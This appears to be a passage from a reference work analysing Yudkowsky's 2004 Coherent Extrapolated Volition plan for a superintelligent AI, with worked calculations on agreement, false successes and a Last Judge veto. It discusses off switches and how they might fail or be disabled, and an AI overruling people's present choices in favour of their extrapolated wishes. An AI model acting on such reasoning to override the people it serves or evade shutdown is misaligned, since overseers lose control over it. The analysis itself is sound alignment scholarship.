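Yudkowsky took most of this back within two pages. He had realized that he was describing both a world people might like to live in and an initial dynamic, the first procedure for asking them what world they want. He now treated the rules about coherence and influence as part of that world. In the initial dynamic they could do harm, because people would need unrealistic unanimity to replace the programmers' rules with better ones. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove if removing it also takes compromise. So he wanted "a sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, and would include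 the earlier rules only if they didn't get in the way.

This makes sense if the programmers' first attempt is poor. But rewriting the procedure is the most consequential thing humanity's volition can do, and he didn't say how much agreement it would require. A majority too small to impose one rule under the original procedure might still be able to change how all rules are made.

### More than one acceptable answer

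By 2004 Yudkowsky's plan no longer required every competent team to build the same Friendly AI. He wrote that different initial dynamics might all lead to the same final one, or might settle into different, self-consistent ones. The AI could look for one that was obviously best. If several remained, each best by its own standard, his answer was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. He thought a unifying moral theory "quite unlikely", so he expected that moral questions would have no single answer and that people would settle them partly by making decisions.

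Coherent Extrapolated Volition also weakened programmer independence. Yudkowsky now expected the programmers' choices to make huge differences to humanity's future, just as a bird chirping outside their window might. Even handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He asked only that programmers not use their position to favor themselves. If the random numbers used to start the program could affect who ended up ruling Australia, he would roll thirteen dice to choose them. Choosing by dice relies on the 2001 condition that nobody can tell in advance who will gain.

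Yudkowsky also changed what the AI would work from, replacing the shared traits of the panhuman layer with a detailed model of each individual mind. Ideally the AI would approximate what you would think if you gained new knowledge, thought for a year, and then let your opinions change over fifty years of growing up. It would also model people's influence on each other, since nobody grows up making every decision alone.

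Everybody's religion, politics and personal history therefore enter the calculation, though they may have little effect on the result. Yudkowsky thought that most individual details might only add spread, or might not agree with other people's well enough to matter. The AI would then act mainly on widely shared traits, much as in 2001, but only after finding that the rest made no difference. This would test his earlier doubt that the personality layer mattered.

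The AI in Coherent Extrapolated Volition wouldn't have to predict each person accurately to measure agreement. As with a good opinion poll, it might estimate with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition, and still be unsure about any particular individual.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky still thought that wishes would agree more after extrapolation. He listed four sources of disagreement that it could reduce:

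- People disagree about plain facts, and knowing more would correct their mistakes.
- They find poor solutions to problems, and would find better ones if they thought faster, a phrase he also used for thinking more intelligently.
- They act on impulses that would matter less if they were more the people they wished they were.
- They make decisions that they wouldn't want the AI to count as part of their volition.

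The argument from factual mistakes is the same as the one about the traffic factions, but knowledge can also end an agreement. Two countries may both want peace because each overestimates the other's army, and if they learn the truth, the stronger one may change its mind. People can also become less alike as each becomes more like the person they wish to be. A monk and a soldier, for example, may have less in common once each is closer to their own ideal.

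*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that people build their moral cultures on a shared human core. It describes coherent extrapolated volition as perhaps the purest expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover. This is a strong objection to the 2001 argument, which depended on a shared core, but a weaker one to the 2004 plan, in which the AI looks for agreement and may not find it.

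The same paper retells a thought experiment in which fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share one coherent volition. In Yudkowsky's original, unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice they would give an atheist who was building an AI. The atheist would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they advise him to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, then realize they should do the same. They agree with him about the procedure but expect it to lead everyone to Islam. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether projects this cautious would have anything left to fight over.

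### Does hatred cancel out?

The 2004 essay reuses the laser comparison from 2001, with hatred in place of selfishness. Yudkowsky wrote that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan, so their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, in his account, love everyone, so their wishes add up "like the photons in a laser". He also wrote, as an analogy, that love obeys Bose-Einstein statistics and hatred obeys Fermi-Dirac statistics. Any number of identical particles that obey Bose-Einstein statistics can share the same state, but no two that obey Fermi-Dirac statistics can.

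Replacing selfish aims with hatreds makes the argument harder to defend. Selfish aims might at least point in many directions, but the hatreds in Yudkowsky's examples belong to large groups, which are rarely the same size. India has several times as many people as Pakistan, so equal hatred per person on both sides would fall far short of cancelling out.

A small calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how much this matters. Suppose 60% of a population belong to one group and 40% to another, and each group wants to drive the other out. Give each person a hostility of size 1, with the two groups' hostilities pointing in opposite directions, and a goodwill towards everyone of 0.05. The averages per head are:

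hostility left over = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

shared goodwill = 0.05

Most of the hostility has cancelled out, but what remains is still four times the goodwill. Goodwill would outweigh it only if the larger group made up less than 52.5% of the population. A larger population wouldn't change this, because the remainder is 0.2 per person whether there are a hundred people or six billion.

"Knew more" would change the result by itself only if it reduced hostility on both sides to less than a quarter of its original strength. If knowledge ends some people's hostility completely and leaves everyone else's unchanged, it must do so for more than three-quarters of each group. That might happen if most of the hatred depends on lies about what the other side has done, but probably not if both sides know the facts and want the same land. Reducing hostility on only one side can change which side wins.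 If the majority's hostility falls to 0.5 and the minority's stays at 1, the totals are 0.3 and 0.4, which leaves 0.1 of the minority's hostility, twice the goodwill.

The rest would have to come from "had grown up farther together". Growing up together could raise goodwill above 0.2 through friendship, trade, marriage and argument. It could also combine with better knowledge, so that if hostility fell to 0.4 on both sides and goodwill doubled to 0.1, goodwill would outweigh it by 0.1 to 0.08. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, and thought humanity's volition might choose to leave out others, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But living together can teach people to hate each other, as the history of Belfast shows. Including only the influences that improve people partly decides the result in advance.

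Goodwill also poses a difficulty, because the AI is supposed to work out what people would decide, and two people who love all humanity may still decide differently. One of them might ban alcohol for everyone's good, for example. Their love strengthens the combined result only where it leads them to the same decision.

The rules for coherence do protect the minority better than simple addition. The 40% would strongly object to being driven out, and Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to counter than to create. If a "no" counts one and a half times as much as a "yes", the minority's 0.4 becomes 0.6, enough to block the 60% majority completely. A minority of 10% would need its objections to count nine times as much. But these are among the rules he later demoted, so the initial dynamic might not include them.

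### When humanity wants nothing coherent

The AI can stop safely even if every reason for expecting agreement is wrong. When people asked how the AI would force individual wishes to cohere, Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't. The AI might find that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. If so, changing the question until it produced an answer would defeat the purpose of asking. Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" describes which wishes the AI may act on, and doesn't promise that everyone's wishes will fit together.

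If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI must leave the problem pending rather than guess. It should call a programmer, suspend itself, or carry out a controlled shutdown. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must fail visibly and safely, much like the orderly shutdown Yudkowsky had wanted in 2001 for an AI that had lost all its goals. The attempt should also fail early and harmlessly if the AI finds that it can't predict human moral judgments. Yudkowsky even allowed for the possibility that the AI could predict people well, but would find that they didn't want a machine without an immortal soul to do so.

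Partial disagreement doesn't have to stop the project. Where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. Different wishes may also be compatible. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) gives the example of two people who each want an apple and have no conflict if there are two. Yudkowsky thought people were most likely to agree on obvious necessities, and guessed that they would want only "emergency first aid" for civilization from the AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of his proposal, still has the AI act only "to whatever extent" most people would want the same things. Hibbard's *SIAI CV critique* likewise describes a volition that guides the machine only "if it converges".

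This method depends on the AI measuring agreement correctly. A very detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so the AI may have to use cruder models. Yudkowsky worried that this restriction could bias the results, or prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide on certain questions, including which simulations count as conscious. He had no answer and suggested that readers ask him again in a year. Such a bias could lead the AI to find more agreement than there is, because a crude model may leave out what makes people different.

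### Trying another meaning of "want"

The AI would not have to give up if one definition of "want" failed to produce a coherent answer. Because the word has more than one plausible definition, Yudkowsky thought it acceptable, "albeit dangerous", to try a few. The AI could try only a small number, look only for coherence, and accept a definition that was good enough rather than search for the best. None of the definitions could create agreement where none existed. Finally, a person called the Last Judge would check that the predicted outcome made sense. The Last Judge could look at it only once and answer only yes or no.

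His sample procedure varies how far it extrapolates and tries the steps in two orders. If neither adjustment produces agreement, the AI concludes that humankind doesn't seem to want anything, and stops.

Each attempt is another opportunity for a false success. Suppose humanity really wants nothing coherent, but each definition has an independent 5% chance of showing agreement by mistake. These figures are also this reference's own. The chance of at least one false success in *n* attempts is

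1 − 0.95ⁿ

That risk is about 10% for two attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Testing ten different lengths of extrapolation in both orders makes twenty attempts. The true risk would be lower, because similar lengths should give similar results. But letting the AI choose "how far to extrapolate" allows a larger search than it seems to. The programmers could reduce the risk by requiring stronger agreement on each later attempt, or agreement over a whole range of lengths.

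### If only a fifth of people are nice

An accurate check can still lead to a terrible outcome, since people can agree on something cruel. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20% of people are nice, care about niceness, or would become nice after extrapolation. That fifth of humanity would be enough to supply all the famous examples of kindness. The selfish 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might pass a rule allowing anyone with computing power to create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm the voters unless they cared about fairness. They might also rewrite the initial dynamic to exclude the other 20%, or make sure the 20% grew up selfish too.

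The original rules for coherence might well stop the torture law. Most of the 80% have no great need for it, and the 20% would object strongly and clearly, so they are better placed than the 10% who could counter a muddled 60%. But Yudkowsky describes the 80% as winning a vote, and his revision lets a strong enough win replace the procedure. Demoting the rules therefore weakens a protection in the case that worried him.

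Yudkowsky called this outcome "a real possibility". He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he called his grounds for thinking so "worthless reasoning" and admitted that average people's views rarely reach the history books. When Christian Rovner, who had sent him questions about the plan, objected that it didn't rule out such an outcome, Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

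*Position* (2026), a paper that favors aligning AI with human aspirations over human flaws, makes a similar objection about honesty. If the only standard is what humanity would want, an AI that concluded that idealized people would approve of a kindly deception would carry it out. The paper proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that not even extrapolated wishes can override. This would prevent the deception, but an AI that met this minimum could still enforce the 80%'s torture law. Forbidding cruelty would require another rule, and whoever added it would face Yudkowsky's question of how they knew it was right.

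By 2004, the existence of agreement had become a condition for the AI to check. Yudkowsky still assumed that the agreement would be decent, though with limited confidence. He wrote that extrapolating volition finds the good in human nature, then added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

### Three tries

The programmers could decline to start the AI if the majority was selfish. Yudkowsky forbade them to steer it once it was running, but they could switch it off before the final decision and try again with a different population. They might extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of people in "the 99% niceness bracket".

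Yudkowsky thought the team should have at least three tries. Choosing among three options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and he used this figure to measure the team's influence over the future. Sixteen tries would raise it to four bits, and he warned strongly against going through that many. If the first attempt failed, he thought the team should rethink its whole strategy before making another.

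The measure depends on how many options there are, not on how much they differ. Choosing between the real human population and an imaginary one selected for niceness takes only one bit, but that choice determines whether the selfish 80% have any say.

Searching over definitions of "want" weakens the check somewhat, but the check still concerns real people, and a strict limit on attempts can keep the risk small. Changing the population weakens it more, because the check would no longer measure whether humanity agrees. The idealized generic human is close to the normative human of 2001. Examining that one person might still reveal muddled wishes, but it could not reveal disagreement between people.

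## 2004: correcting the designers' mistakes after the start

Once the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, only the AI can correct the mistakes they missed. Coherent Extrapolated Volition gives this job to the initial dynamic, which predicts what humanity would want and also what humanity would want to replace it with.

Yudkowsky phrased that question in three ways, each broader than the last. The AI could ask which procedure for extrapolating volition people would want, or what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, or it could try to write "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". The result might be another AI, a constitution, a way of making laws or even a god. If people turned out not to want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down in an orderly way.

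The AI needs an initial definition of what people want before it can ask any of this. The definition has to be precise enough to run as code and good enough to handle extremely hard questions. Yudkowsky thought the programmers could spend years testing and adjusting it, and that it could make simple improvements to itself before attempting a complete rewrite. He compared the definition to a seed AI, which doesn't have to start out superintelligent as long as it can improve its own code.

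Coherent Extrapolated Volition sets a lower standard than Yudkowsky had in June 2002, when he was inclined to reject any permanent compromise of humanity's potential and wrote, "If you can't build something eternal and optimal, don't build something eternal." The 2004 plan can tolerate an imperfect procedure because the procedure is meant to be temporary.

Yudkowsky therefore kept the initial dynamic as simple as he could. He had ideas about what would make a good world, such as a few background rules that work like laws of nature and are simple enough for everyone to learn. But he left them out of the code because they were guesses, and each would add another way to fail. He thought that if people wanted such rules, a decent initial dynamic would work that out. He also thought that rules built in from the start would be harder to remove than to add.

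He objected even more strongly to giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Suppose a person's motives add up like the terms of a sum:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅

If the programmers copy only the first ten of 245 human motives, the AI will ignore the other 235, however good the copies are. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky pointed out that people don't really work like this, and the number is only illustrative. The argument doesn't prove that extrapolation would capture all 245 motives. But with extrapolation, the AI looks for motives in people's minds, so one that the programmers forgot could still count.

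### From the AI's judgement to humanity's

The aim of escaping the makers' errors comes directly from Creating Friendly AI. So does the word "renormalization", which in 2004 covers the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself. Looking back at his earlier thinking, Yudkowsky wrote, "I can see the foundations of the extrapolated volition model", although he added that he had been nowhere near the right theory. He recalled first asking what would happen if the programmers got things wrong, and then realizing that an AI with a fixed goal wouldn't let anyone change it. Creating Friendly AI supports his account, since it addresses both problems. Under its causal validity semantics, the AI treats its whole design as the work of fallible people.

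The judge changed between the two papers. In Creating Friendly AI, the AI would judge its own parts by a corrected version of its programmers' moral philosophy. In 2002 Yudkowsky distinguished an AI that models a moral system from an AI that is one, and leaned towards the second.

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer wanted the AI to have a morality separate from humanity's. He also didn't want its goal to be satisfying people's wishes, because it could achieve that by changing people until their wishes were easy to satisfy. In a post to the SL4 list that June, he described an AI that "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". Each of its decisions, including those about its own code, would be its best estimate of what extrapolated humanity would decide.

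The difference matters if extrapolated humanity goes wrong. In 2002 Yudkowsky had tentatively advised his imaginary AI to defy enhanced humans who had all become selfish. The 2004 AI has no separate opinion that could justify such defiance. Yudkowsky wrote that he would refuse to help with certain things however coherently people wanted them, and he thought it proper for the AI to refuse too. But he put no rule in the initial dynamic that would make it refuse.

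Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered it an improvement that the new plan no longer relied on undefined words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken". But the plan still needs a standard for what makes a person wiser. Samantha Atkins had asked Yudkowsky whether the best goal might belong to a few unusually wise people. He replied that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgement of wisdom.

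Yudkowsky used a made-up word to show how defining wisdom this way could become circular. You can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, but you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then ask how that wiser person would define it, and so on. This partly answers Goertzel's complaint that "wiser" requires a standard beyond what people are now, because the standard starts from what people think now and changes in steps. However, the steps may not be improvements, and a mistake in an early step can affect all the later ones.

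### Advice for an enemy

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as careless academics would fill it with tiny smiley faces, and that the academics would probably do it first. To make the question harder, he imagined programmers who keep all of al-Qaeda's moral views but are brilliant and terrified of ruining the future of Islam by making a mistake.

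These programmers end up extrapolating the wishes of all humanity, as they would advise an equally careful atheist to do. They could persuade him by pointing out that he would want them to do the same. Yudkowsky applied this test to himself by asking what advice he would give terrorists who honestly wanted to avoid a disaster.

The test excludes rules that favor whoever proposes them. If Dennis thinks it fair that he should own the world, a bystander can't reply that the bystander should own it instead, because Yudkowsky would delete the bystander's name before reading the advice. The test applies the 2002 Law of Programmer Symmetry to enemies. It also preserves a weaker form of programmer independence, in which the builders may affect the outcome but must choose a procedure they would accept from anyone else.

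Yudkowsky wanted to give people no motive to fight over the initial dynamic, which was also the purpose of "normative political feasibility" in 2001. The 2001 condition removed the motive by leaving very little to win. In his 2004 story, however, the al-Qaeda programmers think the whole future is at stake, and they accept the procedure because they expect it to favor them. They worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they ask for enough extrapolation to bring everyone else to Islam.

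Suppose they think this has an 80% chance of happening, while the atheist thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't. Both prefer the procedure to a fight with even odds. But their estimates of success add up to 160%, so at least one side is badly overconfident, and that side may want to fight if it discovers its mistake.

A rule against building a superintelligence at all also passes the test. Someone who learned that an enemy was building one might well advise him to stop, and would then have to stop as well. To reject this advice, Yudkowsky has to assume that somebody else will build one anyway, which he did believe. Hibbard complained that this part of the plan discounts politics before the Singularity. His complaint is partly justified, because the argument leaves out everyone who is simply trying to take over the world.

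### Why everyone starts together

A rule that gives each person their own extrapolated wish would pass the same test. Yudkowsky accepted it as a possible final arrangement but not as a starting point. If humanity's combined volition favors separate wishes, it can rewrite the procedure to provide them. If the AI starts with separate wishes, no individual's volition can rewrite the rules for how people affect each other, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first attempt. He told Christian Rovner, who had objected as a libertarian, that he would have recommended starting with individual wishes if the procedure could change only from individual to collective.

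Individuals could try to combine later by agreement, but unanimity among six billion people is almost impossible. Even if each person had only an independent one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the average number of refusals would be six, and the chance of none would be about e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. The people who agreed could still form a union, but they couldn't make rules for anyone outside it.

This matters most for those who can't look after their own interests. Yudkowsky's example was a six-month-old baby whose parents want it to grow into a human adult. He doubted that the baby's own mind contains that aim. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might produce a superintelligent infant, and the parents' wishes would count only if something in the baby's volition required it. This seemed to him like "following philosophy off a cliff", though he allowed that a later civilization might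 disagree. A collective start would let the majority decide.

The programmers still have to choose the first population. They would begin with living humans, who would decide whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees would have no part in that decision.

A majority can also take irreversible steps. The selfish 80% that worried Yudkowsky could exclude everyone else in the first rewrite, and those excluded would have no vote to get back in. He guessed that humanity might impose a bill of rights on every later system forever, including after people had changed their minds. A collective start leaves more options open at first, but the majority can close them. An individual start with decent rules would have protected the other 20%.

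### The Last Judge and the off switch

The remaining safeguards are outside the procedure. Yudkowsky thought programmers who adjusted a running AI to get the result they preferred would in effect be taking over the world, but that anyone may refuse to continue a project: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Until the final decision, the programmers could shut the AI down themselves, vote on whether to do so, or leave the choice to a Last Judge. After that decision, they would have no special role.

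The Last Judge, who could only answer yes or no, would have a difficult job. Yudkowsky imagined Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolishing slavery had been a good idea. He expected any future, however good, to horrify people today in some way. The judge would therefore need to be unusually tolerant and broad-minded.

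An example with invented figures illustrates how useful such a judge could be. Suppose an attempt leads to a terrible future 20% of the time, and the judge rejects 90% of terrible futures but also, out of shock, 30% of good ones. The judge then approves a terrible future in 2% of attempts and a good one in 56%. An approved future has about a 3.4% chance of being terrible, down from 20%, but more than half of the rejected futures are good. With up to three independent attempts, the team gets a good future about 89% of the time and a terrible one about 3%, and otherwise launches nothing.

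Further attempts would save some good futures, but they would also let the team keep trying until it got an outcome it liked, so Yudkowsky limited the team to about three tries. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because the same people would probably repeat some of their mistakes.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a later critique on the discussion site LessWrong, describes several ways the off switch could fail. It might not work. Reckless people who are certain of their plan might remove it. If it stopped the AI repeatedly, sensible people might disable it because they blamed a fault in the switch and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. The critique warns against relying on the switch, as a driver might rely too much on a seat belt, but doesn't reject including one.

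It also considers a version in which an extrapolated person holds the switch, whereas Yudkowsky's Last Judge could be an ordinary human. The programmers try to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they have a false belief about what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something else. The resulting mind understands their mistake, but because it isn't based on a human, it feels uncomfortable vetoing a plan that humans started, and it approves a terrible one. Steve wouldn't feel this discomfort, but he doesn't understand the danger, so he doesn't object either. So a check that depends on the same false assumption as the plan may well miss the error.

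Looking at the outcome could also destroy the peace between enemies. If the al-Qaeda programmers discovered that everyone would become an atheist, they would be tempted to interfere. Yudkowsky advised them to put many safeguards around a Last Judge, and not to use their three tries to check whether humanity had followed Islam. The judge must therefore check for disasters without checking which side won. But a sincere believer may consider a world without Islam a disaster, and Yudkowsky didn't explain how such a judge could separate the two questions.

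Mark Waser suggested another safeguard on the SL4 list in May 2004. Several AIs would watch each other, and if one changed itself in a way that proved catastrophic, three others would outvote it and undo the change. Yudkowsky replied with part of a letter he had written a year earlier to Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, in which he compared two separate messengers with a single messenger who has two of every organ.

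Suppose a messenger has ten vital organs, and each has a 10% chance of failing on the way. One messenger arrives about 35% of the time, and if two are sent, at least one arrives about 58% of the time. A single messenger with two of each organ arrives about 90% of the time, because he fails only if both copies of the same organ fail. By this reasoning, one AI with backup parts should be more reliable than several separate AIs.

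The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If the designers made the same moral mistake in every copy, neither arrangement helps. Yudkowsky gave the example of one AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. They might divide the solar system fairly between themselves and leave nothing for people.

### Mistakes the procedure can't find

Some errors in the initial dynamic should be easy to correct. If the programmers forget that people value privacy, the AI can still predict that people would object to losing it, and change its plans. Yudkowsky wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." This correction depends on the AI predicting the objection.

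Suppose the programmers have a false theory of how minds work, and the AI treats it as something people would believe if they "knew more". The AI then predicts the wishes of people who accept the theory. Those people's approval of the initial dynamic would look like confirmation, and they might choose a successor that contains the same mistake.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a more extreme case, a possible extrapolated person called Dave who approves of a procedure only if it produces Dave. Requiring the person a procedure produces to approve of it favors minds like his. In the 2004 plan, Yudkowsky similarly wanted the procedure to be "consistent under reflection". Checking for consistency can expose some errors, but it doesn't show that the procedure is right.

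Even without an outright error, repeated rewriting can turn a small initial difference into a large one. For example, suppose the programmers' method happens to give one group 55% of the influence and another 45%, and each group uses its influence to choose a procedure that favors itself. If a group with share *x* has a share of

*x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

after each rewrite, the larger group goes from 55% to 60%, 69%, 83% and then 96%. If it had started with 45%, it would have fallen to 4% after the same four rewrites. If both groups preferred equality and each rewrite halved the gap, the starting shares would soon stop mattering.

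*Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a post to the SL4 list, raises a related problem. If a person could develop in very different directions depending on their environment, the AI might choose the direction that most people take on average over all plausible environments. The post expresses discomfort with deciding the future this way and asks whether Yudkowsky, as Last Judge, would then call off the plan.

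Yudkowsky had already accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different results, as long as each was a nice place to live. This is reasonable if all the likely results are good. Otherwise someone has to decide which are nice, and the initial dynamic can't do that reliably if it is wrong about what people want.

He also replied more generally that any plan might fail to work as its designers expected. The programmers should do their best, and trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. The AI would have to be much better than the programmers at checking whether an AI works sensibly. They could test this by planting faults and counting how many the AI finds, but they can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about.

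When Rovner asked for firmer guarantees, Yudkowsky answered that either humanity decides the outcome or the programmers do. This is a good argument against letting the programmers write their own morality into the AI. It is less convincing if the first procedure misreads people, because then neither humanity nor the programmers decide the outcome. Yudkowsky didn't say how the team could recognize a satisfactory first procedure, and he left the question of whether the plan needed a Last Judge to future theory. He wrote that the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write.

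## 2004: putting idealized wishes above present ones

When Yudkowsky told Rovner that humanity would decide the outcome, he meant extrapolated humanity. The AI could act on its prediction even where living people disagreed. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason to rank an idealized wish above a present one, and he began with an example of someone making an ordinary mistake about a box.

### Fred and the two boxes

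Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, guessing that the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for doesn't really help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

A friend who knows where the diamond is could open both boxes, hand Fred box B, secretly move the diamond into A, destroy A with a flamethrower, or tell Fred to ask for B. The friend could also let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Only some of these options leave the choice to Fred. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how much somebody else may decide for him, and most of the plan's problems come from that question.

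Yudkowsky gave several descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A: Fred is disappointed, he looks back and wishes he had chosen B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. All of these are true in this example, but in other cases some can be true without the others. A drug could make Fred delighted with an empty box, leaving him with no disappointment or regret, even if he would have refused the drug beforehand. Later satisfaction is weak evidence of what someone wanted, because changing the person can produce it.

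### Can beliefs be separated from wishes?

To correct Fred's belief and keep his wish, the AI has to tell them apart. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, defended a narrower definition than the later essay's, in which your volition is the decision you would make with perfect information. Write *U*(*x*) for how much a person values outcome *x*, *P*(*x* | *a*) for how likely they think *x* is if they take action *a*, and *F*(*x* | *a*) for how often *x* really follows. Then, adding up over all outcomes:

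decision = the action with the highest total of *U*(*x*) × *P*(*x* | *a*)

volition = the action with the highest total of *U*(*x*) × *F*(*x* | *a*)

Wei Dai, another member of the SL4 list, objected that infinitely many combinations of values and beliefs lead to exactly the same choices. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Fred thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in A and values it at 10 wherever he finds it, so A scores 7 and B scores 3. His twin thinks the chance is 30%, but values a diamond from A at 23.3 and one from B at 4.3, so A again scores about 7 and B about 3. If the true chance is 40%, correcting their beliefs would make Fred switch to B, by 6 to 4, while his twin would stay with A, by about 9.3 to 2.6. An observer who saw only their original choices couldn't tell which of them would switch.

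Yudkowsky replied that the AI needn't rely only on people's choices, because it could also look inside their heads. Suppose someone can spin one of two wheels. The first is one-tenth red and wins them chocolate ice cream if it stops on red, while the second is nine-tenths red and wins them vanilla if it stops on red. If they choose the first, most observers would guess that they prefer chocolate, though they might love vanilla and have strange ideas about the wheels. Looking at how their brain produced the choice could confirm the guess. Yudkowsky also doubted that Wei Dai's mathematics allowed for the rules people's beliefs follow, but said he was reasoning intuitively and might be wrong.

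This is a good answer for ice cream, where liking a flavor and judging a wheel are probably quite separate processes. But Yudkowsky expected the two kinds of process to overlap, and they probably overlap most in moral judgements. If Fred thinks that Steve deserves to suffer, it isn't obvious whether the AI should correct this as a belief or respect it as a wish. *a test for those who propose to “extract” or “extrapolate” our preferences* takes the objection further, arguing that a physical description of the world contains no wants, so finding wants in a brain is always an interpretation, and extrapolating them already depends on a system of values.

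### Why Fred doesn't really want to kill Steve

In Yudkowsky's harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the rest. It also finds that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to grow one day into a being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will get stronger over the years, even after he learns that such beings are a myth. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concluded that the killing isn't part of Fred's volition. (He added that he wouldn't kill Steve for Fred in any case.)

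Discounting Fred's motive is a much larger step for the AI than correcting his belief about the boxes. The horror he would feel once his hatred was gone can't justify that step alone, because if the AI removed his scruples instead, he might be just as ashamed of having hesitated. The AI has reason to favor the scruples because Fred would already rather lose his hatred, and he is predicted to hold that view more firmly as he learns more. If he were proud of his hatred, the AI would have much less reason to discount it.

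Yudkowsky used his 2003 word "humane" for the side of Fred that wins, and he now required the extrapolation to include what people wish they were as well as what they are. In the letter to Drexler, he compared people's sense of fairness to their taste for sugar and fat, which persists although the conditions that produced it are gone. He didn't expect an AI without that inheritance to have a humane morality unless somebody built it in.

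### Four improvements and three distances

The plan asks what people would wish if they improved in four ways. The example of the boxes illustrates *knew more*. For *thought faster*, Yudkowsky imagined someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. *Were more the people we wished we were* covers Fred's wish to be free of hatred. *Had grown up farther together* means that the AI shouldn't predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell, because people develop by interacting with one another.

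More knowledge and better thinking can change only how a person pursues their aims. Becoming a better person changes the aims themselves, but in a direction the person already favors. Growing up with other people can change them in directions the person would reject today. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to determine whether Fred would want a given desire to count towards his volition before working out what kind of AI that volition would choose. This gives Fred some say in how the AI idealizes him, although the AI again has to predict his answer.

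Each improvement can take the predicted person further from the real one. Yudkowsky called the person's actual decision "ground zero" and described three distances from it:

- At a short distance, the person would readily agree if somebody explained the wish. Fred and box B are an example.
- At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. Yudkowsky put Fred's rejection of the murder here.
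- At a long distance, the wish makes no sense at all to the person as they are now. It doesn't even annoy them.

A wish about an unfamiliar subject can still be close to the person who has it. A hunter-gatherer would need years of study before he could say how to write a Friendly AI, and he might write different ones depending on how he developed. But he wouldn't want a machine to fill a solar system with paperclips, even before he had heard of either.

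Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely edited their own minds, they would see Fred's regret about Steve much as they see his regret about the box, and would consider both distances short. The AI would be discounting the same strong desire whether or not people were used to such editing. A short distance therefore means that a person would easily accept the correction, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose by it.

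### From the makers' judgement to everybody's wishes

In 2001 Yudkowsky had idealized mainly the makers' moral reasoning, while volition-based Friendliness relied on people's actual requests and consent. His short summaries of Friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". An AI with that goal could warn Fred about box A, but would presumably give him the box if he understood the warning and still insisted.

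In the 2004 plan the AI idealizes everybody's wishes, so it can overrule anyone's present choice. Yudkowsky told Rovner that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, a term he took from the computing rule that one program may not alter another's data. He had ruled out even the slightest effect on people without their consent. Now he wasn't sure, because he thought that removing all such effects would also remove much of human nature, including some of the good. His statement is direct evidence that he had changed his mind, and it doesn't depend on comparing two documents with different subjects.

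The AI could overrule Fred because a wiser Fred would disagree with him. It could also overrule him because most other people's extrapolated wishes agree with each other and conflict with his, even if a wiser Fred would still want what he wants now. The diamond story supports only the first kind of overruling. It gives no reason to put other people's wishes above Fred's when he has made no mistake.

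In June 2004 Michael Roy Ames suggested on the SL4 list that the collective volition was information the AI could use to find out what people want. Yudkowsky answered that it wasn't data, because the AI was meant to be an approximation of that volition. If everything worked, the AI would be "transparent", so that starting it would be a way for extrapolated humanity to act.

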